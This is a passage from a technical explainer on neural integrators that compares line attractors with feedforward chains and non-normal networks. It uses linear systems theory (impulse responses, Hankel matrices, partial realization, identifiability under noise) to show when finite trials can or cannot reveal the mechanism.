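# Telling attractor integrators from feedforward and non-normal ones by their behaviour over finite trials

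## What is an integrator, and which two mechanisms can produce one?

An integrator is a system whose output is the running sum of its past inputs or, in continuous time, their integral. A car's odometer integrates speed into distance, and some brain circuits do much the same. In *Neural Integrators*, a lecture for MIT students, Fee (2018) describes how one group of neurons fires a short burst that encodes the velocity of an eye movement and another turns the burst into a steady signal for the eye's new position. Animals that weigh evidence before a choice also have to integrate, as do desert ants keeping track of the way home and artificial networks trained to add up a stream of numbers.

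An integrator must keep its total after the input stops. This is difficult because an isolated neuron's activity decays with a time constant of 10 to 100 milliseconds, by Fee's figures, while human eyes can stay still in the dark for about 20 seconds (Kleinfeld, 2022, *Linear recurrent networks*). The connections between neurons must therefore make the memory last longer. Theorists have proposed many circuits that could do this. *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained RNNs* (Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2024) describes two linear models, the line attractor and the feedforward chain, as perhaps the most prominent.

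### Recurrent networks, trials and eigenvalues

A recurrent network is a set of units whose activity at one moment feeds into their activity at the next. In the linear case three matrices describe it completely:

s(t+1) = A s(t) + B x(t),  y(t) = C s(t)

Here x(t) is the input at step t, s(t) is the state (the activities of all the units), and y(t) is the output. The matrix A contains the connections among the units, B spreads the input over them, and C combines their activities into the output.

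A trial starts with every unit at zero and runs for some number of steps. The longest trial that anyone observes sets the horizon, T. A delay is a stretch of a trial without input, during which the network has to hold whatever it has gathered so far. Suppose a trial consists of a single input of 1 followed by silence. The outputs that follow, h_1, h_2, h_3 and so on, make up the impulse response, and they equal h_k = C A^(k−1) B. Because the network is linear, these numbers fix its output for every other input as well:

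y(t) = h_1 x(t−1) + h_2 x(t−2) + … + h_t x(0)

The network is therefore an integrator exactly when every h_k equals 1. On trials of at most T steps, only the first T values of h_k matter.

A fixed point is a state that the update leaves unchanged when no input arrives, so that A s = s. An eigenvector is a pattern of activity v that the matrix only rescales, so that A v = λv, where the factor λ is its eigenvalue. Applying the matrix k times multiplies the pattern by λ^k. With λ = 0.5 the pattern halves at every step, with λ = 1 it stays the same, and with λ = 1.1 it grows without limit. The time constant of a decaying pattern is the time it takes to fall to 1/e (about 37%) of its initial size.

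### The line attractor

Seung (1996), in *How the brain keeps the eyes still*, interpreted existing data on eye position as evidence that the persistent firing patterns form an attractive line of fixed points, each representing one eye position. A burst of input moves the state along the line, and the state stays where it is when the burst ends.

Two units are enough to build an integrator. At each step, each unit keeps 0.75 of its own activity and takes 0.25 of its neighbour's, so A = [0.75 0.25; 0.25 0.75], with a semicolon between rows. The pattern (1, 1), in which both units are equally active, has eigenvalue 1, and the pattern (1, −1), a difference between the units, has eigenvalue 0.5. Each unit receives half of each input, and the output is the sum of the two activities. Every input therefore adds its full value to the output permanently, while any difference between the units halves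 at each step.

The input should line up with the eigenvector (1, 1). If it goes only to the first unit, and the output is twice that unit's activity, the impulse response is 2, 1.5, 1.25 and so on, settling at the correct value of 1 after a transient error. Other wirings store other patterns. In Kleinfeld's example, two units excite themselves and inhibit each other, and the circuit integrates the difference between their inputs, whereas the circuit above integrates the sum.

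The line is an attractor because nearby states decay towards it. Khona and Fiete (2021), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, define an attractor as a minimal set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow. They also consider a system tuned so perfectly that every state stays where it is. Such a system could integrate, but noise in any direction would accumulate uncorrected, whereas a line attractor holds activity along the line and removes it in all other directions.

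The mechanism has a well-known cost. Models of neurons usually run in continuous time, where each unit leaks at its own rate with time constant τ and a matrix W holds only the feedback:

τ dr/dt = −r + W r + input

A pattern persists when feedback exactly replaces what leaks away, which again requires an eigenvalue of 1, this time of W. If the eigenvalue is λ, the pattern's time constant is τ/(1 − λ). To stretch a τ of 100 milliseconds to 10 seconds, λ must be 0.99, so the feedback must be accurate to within about 1%. Kleinfeld points out that a drift to 1.01 makes the system unstable. Fee puts the time constant of the real eye-position circuit at about 30 seconds, which requires an accuracy of about 0.3%. In Fee's spiking network, cutting the synaptic weights by 10% makes the stored activity decay, and raising them by 10% makes it grow uncontrollably.

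Seung proposed that learning tunes the feedback, and some evidence supports this. If the eye drifts when it should be still, the image slips across the retina, and this slip could act as an error signal. Fee describes experiments in which goldfish received visual feedback as if their integrator were leaky or unstable, and over time the integrator changed in response. This shows that the circuit is adjustable. It is less clear whether learning can keep the feedback accurate to within a fraction of a percent, and Fee concludes that the model is less robust than the real integrator.

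### The feedforward chain

Goldman (2007), in *Integration as sequence detection in a feedforward neural integrator*, showed that integration needs no feedback at all. Line up the units in stages. Input enters the first stage, each stage hands its activity to the next, and a readout adds up all the stages. With three stages and one time step per stage, the connections are

N = [0 0 0; 1 0 0; 0 1 0]

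The input goes to unit 1, and the readout weights are (1, 1, 1). A pulse sits in unit 1 after one step, in unit 2 after two and in unit 3 after three. Wherever it sits, the readout counts it once. After the fourth step it has dropped off the end, so the impulse response is 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …

All three eigenvalues of N are zero, so no pattern of activity sustains itself, and the only fixed point is zero activity. The memory is held in how far the activity has moved along the chain, and it lasts until the activity runs out of stages.

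In continuous time the hand-over is more gradual, because each stage smooths its input with a time constant τ, so later stages respond later and for longer. Goldman showed that suitable weights still give a nearly perfect integral over a time of order Nτ, where N is here the number of stages. A 10-second memory built from 100-millisecond units therefore takes about a hundred stages. A single unit with perfectly tuned feedback could in principle do the same. The later, fuller paper, *Memory without feedback in a neural network* (2009), extended the mechanism to recurrently wired networks and found that they too can be tuned into perfect integrators.

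Sources differ on whether the chain avoids the fine-tuning problem. Qian and colleagues call chains more robust to mistuned synapses than line attractors, while Goldman found the two about equally robust when all weights change by the same factor. Both can be right. If every link in a hundred-stage chain has a weight of 0.99 instead of 1, the hundredth output after a pulse is 0.99^99, or about 0.37, the same as for a line attractor with eigenvalue 0.99. With 1.01 in place of 0.99, both outputs grow to about 2.7. The pulse then leaves the chain, whereas activity on the line attractor keeps growing for as long as the trial lasts. A uniform error therefore affects the two mechanisms equally over a short trial, but it cannot make the chain's activity grow without limit, provided it opens no path backwards from later stages to earlier ones.

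### How a chain can hide in recurrent wiring

A chain like N is easy to spot from its connections when each stage is a single unit. But the stages can also be patterns of activity spread over all the units, and then the wiring looks thoroughly recurrent.

Take three patterns over three units, each of length one and all at right angles to each other: q1 = (−1, 2, 2)/3, q2 = (2, −1, 2)/3 and q3 = (2, 2, −1)/3. Now choose connections that turn q1 into q2, q2 into q3, and q3 into nothing. The matrix that does this is

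A = (1/9) × [2 2 8; 5 −4 2; −4 5 2]

Every unit connects to every other unit and to itself. The input enters along q1, and the readout adds the three units, as before. A single pulse then produces the following activity.

| Steps after the pulse | Units of the plain chain | Units of the rewired network | Output of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | −1/3, 2/3, 2/3 | 1 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 2/3, −1/3, 2/3 | 1 |
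| 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 2/3, 2/3, −1/3 | 1 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

A recording of unit 1 in the rewired network would show its activity dip, rise and stay up for a step, with no sign of a relay. Goldman warned that real neurons would generally carry mixtures of the underlying delayed responses, which might make the delay line hard to recognise. A network like this, whose wiring is recurrent but whose activity patterns form a chain, is functionally feedforward.

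The Schur decomposition finds the hidden chain by rewriting a square matrix as A = Q T Qᵀ, where the columns of Q are patterns at right angles to each other and T is triangular. (Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and leave 2-by-2 blocks on the diagonal.) The diagonal of T lists the eigenvalues, which give how strongly each pattern sustains itself. The entries on one side of the diagonal give how strongly each pattern drives later ones, and no pattern drives an earlier one. For the rewired network, taking q1, q2 and q3 as the columns of Q gives back T = N, the plain chain. *Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification* applies the decomposition to an interaction matrix fitted to neural data and interprets the off-diagonal entries as hidden feedforward structure. The decomposition is not unique, as the same paper notes, because the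 patterns can be reordered, so their order in a particular T is partly the analyst's choice.

The decomposition also shows how normal and non-normal matrices differ. A matrix A is normal if A Aᵀ = Aᵀ A. This holds exactly when A has a full set of orthogonal eigenvectors, and then T contains no feedforward links, so each pattern decays, persists or rotates without driving the others. All symmetric matrices are normal, including that of the two-unit line attractor above. The chain's matrix N is non-normal, because N Nᵀ has 0, 1, 1 on its diagonal and Nᵀ N has 1, 1, 0. Its only eigenvector, up to scaling, is activity in the last stage, so it lacks the full set of three.

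Eigenvalues predict the short-run behaviour of a non-normal network poorly. Doubling the strength of the links in the three-stage chain makes a pulse of size 1 grow to 2, then 4, then vanish, although every eigenvalue is still zero, which would suggest immediate decay. A non-normal network can still have a line attractor, because its matrix can have both an eigenvalue of 1 and feedforward links. The symmetric attractor and the pure chain are the two extremes of a range.

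Larger, nonlinear networks can work as chains too. Hardy and Buonomano (2018), in *Encoding Time in Feedforward Trajectories of a Recurrent Neural Network Model*, trained networks of 600 excitatory and 600 inhibitory units to respond to a 50-millisecond input with a five-second sequence in which each unit became active once. The networks learned the sequence and fell silent afterwards, and the trained excitatory connections ran both forwards and backwards along it. Because the sequence was the training target, the result shows that a recurrent network can work as a chain, but not that a network trained only to add would become one. Their definition of a chain is also narrower than Goldman's. It requires each unit to fire only once per sequence, so the three-unit network in the table would not meet it.

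### What there is to find out

The two-unit line attractor and the three-stage chain both have h_1 = h_2 = h_3 = 1, so when they start from zero, they give the same output to every input in trials of up to three steps. An observer with a horizon of T = 3 sees two perfect integrators and cannot tell from their behaviour which mechanism produced which.

But the two mechanisms behave differently outside those trials. On a fourth step, the chain loses its oldest input and the line attractor does not. If the line attractor loses one of its two units, the survivor keeps 0.75 of its activity per step, so the memory leaks from the start. If the chain loses its last stage, the output is still perfect for two steps and then drops to zero. The biological evidence on damage is limited. Kleinfeld reports that experiments in which a neuron is removed lead to loss of integration, and calls them supportive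 of the line attractor but equivocal. A direct push on the line attractor's internal state lasts if it is along the line and fades if it is across it, while any push on the chain is gone within three steps.

Saying that a trained network "uses a line attractor" therefore claims much more than saying that it integrates. Qian and colleagues cite several recent papers in which researchers made the stronger claim, proposing from models fitted to recorded neural activity that line attractors underlie the accumulation of internal drives and of reward.

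How much evidence such a claim needs depends on what one is trying to identify. The least demanding goal is to identify the input-output rule at all trial lengths, which means the sequence h_1, h_2, h_3, … continued past T. This would distinguish the three-stage chain from a true integrator, but it would not fully determine the mechanism. Khona and Fiete's system in which every state persists can have the same impulse response as a line attractor, staying at 1 forever, but it does not correct perturbations off the line as a line attractor does.

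A more demanding target is the qualitative mechanism, meaning whether the network has a line of fixed points that attracts nearby states or a sequence of patterns that activity passes through before dying out. The plain chain and its rewired twin have the same qualitative mechanism, although they share almost no connections. Telling them apart requires the exact weights, up to a relabelling of the units. Qian and colleagues consider it extremely challenging to infer exact weights from activity alone, even with every relevant neuron recorded, and think identifying the qualitative mechanism is more realistic. Knowing the type of mechanism is also enough to make most of the predictions about longer trials, damage and pushes.

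## Can a network with no attractor match an integrator exactly on every trial of a task?

A linear network that runs in discrete time steps can exactly match the output of a perfect integrator on every trial of up to T steps without having a line attractor, provided it has at least T units. With fewer units it cannot, because a linear network that small either makes an error within T steps or integrates perfectly for ever. Both statements have short proofs, and most of the related theory comes from control engineering and coding theory, where people wanted to reconstruct a system from a limited record of its output.

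### What trials of T steps reveal

In discrete time, a system's impulse response is the sequence of numbers h_j = C A^(j−1) B, which control engineers call its Markov parameters. No output up to step T depends on any value after h_T, so two networks that share h_1 to h_T are behaviourally equivalent up to T, meaning that they give the same output to every input sequence on every trial of T steps or fewer. A single trial of T steps with one pulse at the start gives h_1 to h_T directly, and further trials of that length add no information about the network.

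*Construction of Minimal Linear State-Variable Models from Finite Input-Output Data* (Tether, 1970) states the equivalence as a proposition and calls its proof obvious. Tether saw the freedom it leaves as an advantage, because an engineer who cares about a system's output for only a limited time can replace a large system, even one with infinitely many state variables, with a small one that behaves identically for that long.

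The equivalence depends on starting from zero. If the last unit of a chain starts at 1 and the others at 0, the output is 1 at first and then drops to 0 without any input, which an integrator's output never does. *Informativity for Data-driven Prediction* (2026) gives the dimension of the space of possible input-output records for a linear system with one input. It is the number of steps plus the system's order, which is the smallest number of state variables that can produce the behaviour. Over ten steps, the dimension is 11 for an integrator and 15 for a five-unit chain, and the difference comes entirely from the starting states. Running trials back to back without a reset has a similar effect, since it amounts to one longer trial.

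The scored output of a task may also depend on only some of the T numbers. Suppose inputs arrive only on the first two steps and only the output at step 5 counts. That output is h_5 x(0) + h_4 x(1), so h_4 and h_5 must equal 1 to match an integrator, but h_1, h_2 and h_3 can be anything. If the inputs vary on every step, the final output depends on all T numbers, and they can be recovered from enough different trials.

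### A five-unit chain against a one-unit integrator

The smallest integrator has N = 1, where N is the number of units. Its single unit keeps all its activity and adds each new input, so A = B = C = 1 and h_j = 1 for every j. The plain chain, extended from three units to five, has h_j = 1 up to j = 5 and h_j = 0 afterwards. The table gives the outputs of both networks for the input sequence 2, −1, 3, 0, 1, 4, −2.

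| Step | Latest input | Output of the integrator | Output of the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| 7 | −2 | 7 | 6 |

The chain's output is the sum of the last five inputs. At step 6 the first input, 2, has left the chain, so the total is 2 too low. At step 7 the second input, −1, has left too, and the error shrinks to 1. If the first two inputs had been 2 and −2, the chain would have given the right answer at step 7 by accident. A single long trial can therefore miss the difference if the lost inputs cancel. A single pulse avoids this problem because there is no other input to cancel it.

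Now add one connection, from the last unit back to the first, with weight e. A pulse reaches unit 5 at step 5 and re-enters unit 1 at step 6, multiplied by e. It then travels down the chain again. The impulse response becomes

h_j = 1 for j = 1 to 5, e for j = 6 to 10, e² for j = 11 to 15, and so on.

For a chain of N units, the same connection leaves the first N values of h_j at 1 and makes h_j = e for N < j ≤ 2N. Networks with different values of e therefore produce identical outputs on trials of N steps or fewer, even though they range from total forgetting at e = 0 to permanent memory at e = 1. In the five-unit chain, e = 0.5 would change the last two outputs in the table to 8 and 6.5, and with e = 0.99 the network still retains about 83% of a pulse at step 100. With e above 1, the stored activity grows each time it goes around the loop.

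Only the member of the family with e = 1 has a line of fixed points. At a fixed point, each unit's activity must equal that of the unit before it, so all five are equal, and unit 1's activity must also equal e times unit 5's. Unless e = 1, both conditions hold only when every activity is zero. Even at e = 1, the network does not pull nearby states back to the line. For every e between −1 and 1, the network's only attractor is the state with zero activity, yet it still integrates perfectly for five steps.

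### How long the match can last

In a pure chain of N units, all activity from an input is gone after N steps, so A^N = 0 and h_(N+1) = C A^N B = 0, whereas an integrator has h_(N+1) = 1. A pure chain must therefore have at least T units to match an integrator for T steps.

One might hope to get by with fewer units by letting the stages leak, oscillate or feed back on each other. The Cayley-Hamilton theorem rules this out for linear networks. It states that every square matrix satisfies its own characteristic equation, the polynomial equation whose solutions are the eigenvalues. For an N-unit network this means that there are numbers a_1 to a_N with

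A^N = a_1 A^(N−1) + a_2 A^(N−2) + … + a_N I

where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying by C on the left and by A^(k−1) B on the right gives a rule for the impulse response:

h_(N+k) = a_1 h_(N+k−1) + a_2 h_(N+k−2) + … + a_N h_k

Each value after the first N is a weighted sum of the N values before it, with fixed weights a_1 to a_N. Suppose an N-unit linear network integrates perfectly for N + 1 steps, so that h_1 to h_(N+1) all equal 1. Since h_(N+1) is a weighted sum of N ones, the weights must add up to 1. Then h_(N+2) also equals 1, as does every later value, so the network integrates perfectly forever. Weights that add up to 1 also make 1 a solution of the characteristic equation, so A has an eigenvalue of 1 and the network has a line of fixed points. The argument does not show that the line attracts nearby states.

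The bound cannot be improved, because the N-unit chain matches the integrator exactly for N steps and fails on the next. The bound is a special case of a result about any two linear systems, of orders n1 and n2. When both receive the same input, the difference between their outputs is the output of a single linear system with n1 + n2 state variables, whose impulse response is the difference between their impulse responses. If that difference is zero for n1 + n2 steps, it stays zero for ever, by the weighted-sum rule. Here the network has order N and the integrator has order 1, so n1 + n2 is N + 1.

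Massey (1969) proved a closely related result in *Shift-Register Synthesis and BCH Decoding*, a paper on error-correcting codes. A linear feedback shift register is a row of L storage cells in which each new digit is a fixed weighted sum of the previous L digits. The impulse response of an L-unit network follows the same rule. Massey showed that if a register of length L produces the first n digits of a sequence but gets the next one wrong, any register that produces all n + 1 digits must have length at least n + 1 − L. The theorem covers real numbers as well as binary digits. A register of length 1 can produce a constant run of ones, so if a network's impulse response is 1 for exactly T steps and then takes any other value, whether 0, 0.999 or 2, the network must have at least T units.

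This limit applies only to exact matches. A single unit that keeps 0.999 of its activity at each step makes its first error at step 2, but its response to a pulse is then off by only a thousandth.

Whether the limit matters in practice depends on how many steps a trial has, and therefore on how long each step is. A two-second trial has 100 steps if each lasts 20 milliseconds and 2,000 if each lasts one millisecond. A linear network of 200 units could work as a perfect chain in the first case but not in the second. Hardy and Buonomano's networks had 1,200 units and five-second sequences, so they had more units than steps if a step lasts longer than about 4 milliseconds. Their units were nonlinear, however, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. With very short steps, a perfect chain also needs large weights. A unit with a time constant of 100 milliseconds keeps 0.99 of its activity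 over one millisecond. To clear that activity in a single step and pass all of it to the next unit, the network would need self-inhibition with a weight of 99 and a forward link with a weight of 100.

### What knowing the size of the network adds

Finite data can show conclusively whether a linear network is a perfect integrator if the number of units has a known upper limit. With at most N units, one pulse followed by N + 1 noise-free outputs is enough. Identifying the input-output rule of an arbitrary N-unit network takes up to 2N outputs, because two such networks can agree for 2N − 1 steps and then differ. For a network of 100 units, checking for integration takes 101 outputs, and learning the whole rule takes up to 200.

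These numbers assume a pulse input and a starting state of zero. *Beyond the fundamental lemma* (Camlibel and Rapisarda, 2024) covers the harder case of one record with ordinary inputs and an unknown starting state. It calls the data informative if all the systems that could have produced them, within stated limits on size, have the same number of state variables and differ only in the choice of coordinates for the state. The older "fundamental lemma" gives a sufficient condition for this. With one input and an upper limit of N on both the number of state variables and the lag (roughly, how many successive outputs it takes to pin down the state), the lemma requires sufficiently varied inputs and at least 4N − 1 steps, or 399 for N = 100. The paper gives conditions that are both necessary and sufficient, and shows that data can be informative without meeting the lemma's requirements.

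All these results depend on a limit on network size. The limit is known for a trained artificial network, because someone chose the number of units, but it is usually unknown for a brain circuit. Without a limit, any finite run of correct outputs could have come from a long enough feedforward chain.

Camlibel and Rapisarda also assume that the true system is minimal, meaning that no system with fewer state variables has the same input-output behaviour. De Schutter (2000), in *Minimal state-space realization in linear system theory*, gives Kalman's equivalent condition that the input can steer the state anywhere and the outputs are enough to reconstruct the state. The two-unit line attractor described earlier meets neither requirement. Its input drives both units equally, so it never creates a difference between them, and the readout takes their sum, so a difference would not show in the output.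 Removing this difference as a state variable leaves a single unit with exactly the same input-output behaviour. But the line attracted nearby states because the difference decayed, so the reduction removes what made the network an attractor.

### The smallest network that fits the data

A realization is a choice of A, B and C that produces a given input-output behaviour. The partial realization problem is to find one that reproduces a finite list h_1 to h_T with as few state variables as possible. Gragg and Lindquist (1983), in *On the Partial Realization Problem*, begin by pointing out that a realization always exists. Their example, the shift realization, is a feedforward chain of T units with readout weights h_1 to h_T. With suitable readout weights, a chain of T units can therefore imitate any linear network for T steps, so its success at imitating an integrator reflects the flexibility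 of chains and has little to do with integration.

To find the smallest realization, engineers arrange the impulse response in a Hankel matrix, whose entry in row i and column k is h_(i+k−1). Column k lists the effect of an input given k steps ago on the current and later outputs. The rank of the matrix is the largest number of columns that can be chosen so that none is a weighted sum of the other chosen columns. It equals the number of separate quantities the network must store about its past inputs to produce its future outputs. Each entry is the product of C A^(i−1) and A^(k−1) B, so the whole matrix is the product of one matrix with N columns and one with N rows, and its rank cannot exceed N. According to De Schutter, several researchers independently found in the 1960s that the rank of the full, infinite Hankel matrix is exactly the order of the smallest realization.

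For the integrator, every entry is 1 and the rank is 1, because it only has to store the running total. For the five-unit chain, the rank is 5. The chain must store the last five inputs separately because each drops out at a different time.

Five-step trials fill in only part of the matrix:

| | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| i = 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ? |
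| i = 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ? | ? |
| i = 4 | 1 | 1 | ? | ? | ? |
| i = 5 | 1 | ? | ? | ? | ? |

The mechanism depends on the values that replace the question marks. Ones in every position give the integrator, with rank 1, and zeros give the chain, with rank 5. The closing weight puts e in every position. Subtracting each row from the one above it then leaves 1 − e in a different column each time, so the rows are independent and the rank is 5 unless e = 1. The behaviour therefore still takes five state variables when e = 0.999, and the number drops to one only when e = 1.

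The e family is a small part of the set of five-unit networks that match the integrator on five-step trials. The values h_6 to h_10 can be anything, as long as h_6 is not 1, and each choice corresponds to a five-unit network with its own input-output rule. By the same count, a 100-unit network tested on 50-step trials has 150 further impulse-response values that the trials do not constrain. These all equal 1 only for the integrator. This count does not show how likely a trained network is to be an integrator, because training does not pick networks at random.

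Tether found a test for whether a list of T values has a unique smallest realization. For each way of writing T as a sum of two positive whole numbers, p + q, the test forms the Hankel matrix with p rows and q columns and checks whether adding either a row or a column raises its rank. The smallest realization is unique up to a change of basis if and only if, for some split, neither addition raises the rank. Its continuation beyond T is then unique too. A list of ones passes whenever T is at least 2, since every matrix of ones has rank 1. Gragg and Lindquist show that the smallest realization is unique exactly when the list is at least twice as long as the realization's order.

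The smallest network that fits 1, 1, …, 1 is therefore always the one-unit integrator, apart from trivial rescaling such as doubling the input weight and halving the readout weight. This integrator is a line attractor whose only states are those on the line. A longer run of ones does not change which network is smallest, but it is stronger evidence for the integrator, because each additional step of perfect integration raises by one the number of units that any other linear network must have to fit the sequence.

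Choosing the attractor over the chain thus rests on a preference for few state variables that does not come from the data. That preference makes sense for someone building a compact model, as Tether was. It is harder to justify for a trained network with hundreds of units, which has the extra state variables whether or not a smaller network would do. If every pattern of activity must eventually die away, a network needs at least T units to match an integrator for T steps. With T units, the plain chain can do it, and so can a chain with any closing weight between −1 and 1. Training also affects which solution a network reaches. *On the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Temporal Extrapolation* (Cohen-Karlik, Ben David and colleagues, 2022) shows that, for one simple kind of task, some networks fit unlimited training data yet fail on longer sequences, while gradient descent finds networks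 that extrapolate perfectly under certain assumptions about the initial weights.

With real measurements, the preference for small models becomes explicit. Suppose noise turns the first three values into 1, 0.99 and 1.01. The 2-by-2 Hankel matrix [1 0.99; 0.99 1.01] has rank 2, so no one-unit network fits the values exactly. De Schutter describes the usual remedy: compute the matrix's singular values, which measure how much each independent component contributes, decide how many are significant, and drop the rest. Here the singular values are about 1.995 and 0.015. Most analysts would keep the first and drop the second, which gives back a one-unit network close to an integrator. That may well be right, but the analyst has chosen the order by deciding what counts as noise.

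### What one more step can change

The smallest realization can change abruptly as the list grows. Gragg and Lindquist work through the sequence 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and so on. One state variable is enough for the first three values. The fourth value raises the number needed from one to three, because it breaks the run of ones and Massey's bound takes effect. At that point the smallest realization has two free parameters. The fifth value fixes one and the sixth fixes the other. The seventh value raises the number of state variables to four, which is enough for the rest of the sequence.

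The same thing happens when a five-unit chain makes its first error. Producing the list 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 takes five state variables, and determining a network of that size takes ten values, so these six leave four parameters open. The plain chain continues with zeros. Another five-unit network, in which each new value is twice the previous one minus twice the value five steps back, fits the same six numbers but continues with −2, −6, −14, −30. The first error rules out an integrator in both cases, but it does not show whether the activity will vanish or grow without limit.

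Byrnes and Lindquist (1982), in *The stability and instability of partial realizations*, showed that this kind of reversal is common enough to matter. They call a discrete-time linear network stable if all its eigenvalues lie strictly inside the unit circle, so that every pattern decays, and completely unstable if they all lie outside. A list of values is stable if at least one of its smallest realizations is stable. They proved that cutting a stable list short or extending it can produce a list whose smallest realizations are all completely unstable.

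The values 1, 2, 1.75, 1.25 come from a two-unit network in which each value equals the previous one minus a quarter of the one before that. Both eigenvalues are 0.5, so the activity decays after a brief rise, an example of the transient growth that non-normal networks can produce. Yet the smallest network that fits just the first two values is a single unit that doubles its activity at every step. Conversely, the values 1 and 0.5 fit a single unit that halves its activity at every step, but the continuation 1, 0.5, −2, −10 has a unique smallest realization with both eigenvalues equal to 2.

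Byrnes and Lindquist found an open set of examples for each of these reversals, so slightly changing the values does not remove the effect. They concluded that one cannot infer the stability of a system from the stability of its partial realizations. This answered Kalman's question about whether stability would normally survive.

A perfect integrator has an eigenvalue of 1, which is on the unit circle, the border between leaking and growing without limit. Any error in the data can therefore push the smallest model that fits the data to one side or the other. The model leaks if the first two values are 1 and 0.99, and grows without limit if they are 1 and 1.01.

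## Does the match survive continuous time, noise and nonlinear units?

In continuous time, a finite linear network cannot match an integrator exactly without being one, but it can come so close that no realistic measurement would show the difference. Nonlinear networks can again match an integrator exactly, sometimes with far fewer units than the linear theory requires. How much a small mismatch matters depends on noise, which limits the differences that a given number of trials can reveal.

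### A chain of leaky units

The discrete chain passes on all its activity at every step, while leaky units pass theirs on gradually. Take N of them in a row, each with time constant τ and each driving the next with weight 1:

τ dr_1/dt = −r_1 + input,  τ dr_k/dt = −r_k + r_(k−1) for k = 2 to N

A brief pulse at time 0 sets r_1 to 1. Solving the equations in order gives each unit's activity:

r_k(t) = e^(−t/τ) (t/τ)^(k−1) / (k−1)!

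The readout adds up all N units, so the impulse response is

h(t) = e^(−t/τ) [1 + t/τ + (t/τ)²/2! + … + (t/τ)^(N−1)/(N−1)!]

This is the probability that a Poisson variable with mean t/τ is less than N. A Poisson variable counts random events that happen independently at a constant average rate. The pulse can be pictured as many particles, each hopping to the next stage at random moments, on average once every τ. The readout counts the particles that have made fewer than N hops.

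With N = 100 and τ = 100 milliseconds, the output after a pulse of size 1 is as follows.

| Time after the pulse | Average number of hops | Output of the chain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 50 | 0.9999999997 |
| 7 s | 70 | 0.9996 |
| 10 s | 100 | 0.487 |
| 13 s | 130 | 0.003 |

In continuous time, the chain's output falls over several seconds around the 10-second mark instead of at a single step. This happens because the number of hops varies between particles, with a standard deviation of √(t/τ). Keeping 99.9% of a pulse for 10 seconds therefore takes about 133 stages instead of 100.

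A pulse at the start of the trial is also the input that shows the loss most clearly. If the input is constant for seven seconds, most of it is recent, so the chain's total falls short by only about one part in 80,000.

### Why the match can no longer be exact

In continuous time, every linear network with finitely many units has the impulse response h(t) = C e^(At) B, where A now includes the leak. This is a sum of exponentials, some of which may oscillate or be multiplied by powers of t. The sum is analytic, so its value and derivatives at one instant determine the whole curve. If h(t) equals 1 throughout an interval, even one lasting a millisecond, all its derivatives there are zero, so h(t) equals 1 at all other times too and the network holds the pulse perfectly forever.

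In continuous time, derivatives at time 0 take the place of the discrete theory's time steps. The N-stage chain starts at exactly 1, its first N − 1 derivatives are zero, and its Nth derivative is −1/τ^N. By the Cayley-Hamilton theorem, a linear network of this size whose first N derivatives were all zero would be a perfect integrator. So no imperfect linear network of this size can match the integrator to more derivatives than the chain does.

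A perfect recording of any short stretch of output would in principle expose the chain, but the difference is far too small to detect in practice. One second after the pulse, the hundred-stage chain has lost about 5 × 10^−63 of the pulse. For roughly the first 3.8 seconds, the loss is smaller than the rounding error of double-precision arithmetic, so even a computer simulation would normally miss it.

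The argument applies only to systems with a finite number of state variables, and a pure transmission delay needs infinitely many. Suppose a pulse travels along a cable at constant speed and the readout sums the activity along the whole cable. The output is exactly 1 until the pulse reaches the end, and then it is 0.

Exact equality also returns if inputs arrive only as pulses on a regular grid of times and the observer reads the output only at those times. For example, two leaky units in a row can have readout weights of −1.95 for the first and 4.67 for the second (to two decimals). With the unrounded weights, the output is exactly 1 at times τ and 2τ after a pulse, but it rises to about 1.13 in between and drops to 0.60 by 3τ. In general, N leaky units can match N such readings exactly, the same limit as in discrete time.

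### How many trials a small difference takes

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much experimentation is needed to establish a claim about a network's mechanism when the results are noisy. The test may assert the claim falsely with probability at most α. A trial's evidence for the true network over a rival is the logarithm of how many times more probable the result is under the true network. The information distance, D*, is the average evidence per trial against the closest rivals that would make the claim false, when the experimenter chooses the most informative mix of the available experiments.

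If D* is zero, a valid test asserts the claim with probability at most α, however many trials it uses. If D* is positive, any valid test that is sure to eventually assert the claim needs at least log(1/α)/D* trials on average, which is about 3/D* for α = 0.05.

This separates exact from practical non-identifiability, which are easy to confuse. The discrete chain and the integrator are exactly non-identifiable on trials within the chain's length, because their outputs are equal and D* is zero. The leaky chain and the integrator are practically non-identifiable on short trials. Their outputs differ, so D* is positive, but telling them apart may take an impractically large number of trials.

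Suppose an observer knows that a network is either a perfect integrator or the hundred-stage leaky chain. After a pulse of size 1, the observer reads the output once, at the end of the trial, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ = 0.05. If the two predicted outputs differ by Δ, each trial provides Δ²/(2σ²) units of evidence on average. For seven-second trials, Δ is 0.00043 and the bound on the number of trials is about 81,000, or more than six days of continuous testing. For five-second trials, the bound is about 1.5 × 10^17, or 23 billion years. Halving the noise cuts the number of trials by a factor of four, but no plausible improvement would make the five-second experiment feasible. Trials that run past the chain's memory need far fewer repetitions.

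A perfect attractor has an eigenvalue of exactly 1, but a leaky network with an eigenvalue slightly below 1 can approximate it as closely as one likes. The theory therefore gives an information distance of zero for the claim "the eigenvalue is exactly 1", and this is true of long trials and noisy internal recordings as well as short behavioural trials. Enough trials can show that a network leaks, but no number of trials can rule out a very small leak.

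A weaker claim may still take few trials to test, depending on the alternatives. With the same noise and five-second trials, two or three trials on average are enough to distinguish a perfect integrator from a single leaky unit with a time constant of one minute, because the leaky unit has lost 8% of the pulse by the end of each trial. Those trials barely help distinguish the perfect integrator from the hundred-stage chain. An experimenter who considers only leaky attractors as alternatives will therefore be far more confident in the attractor than the data justify.

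### Slow leaks

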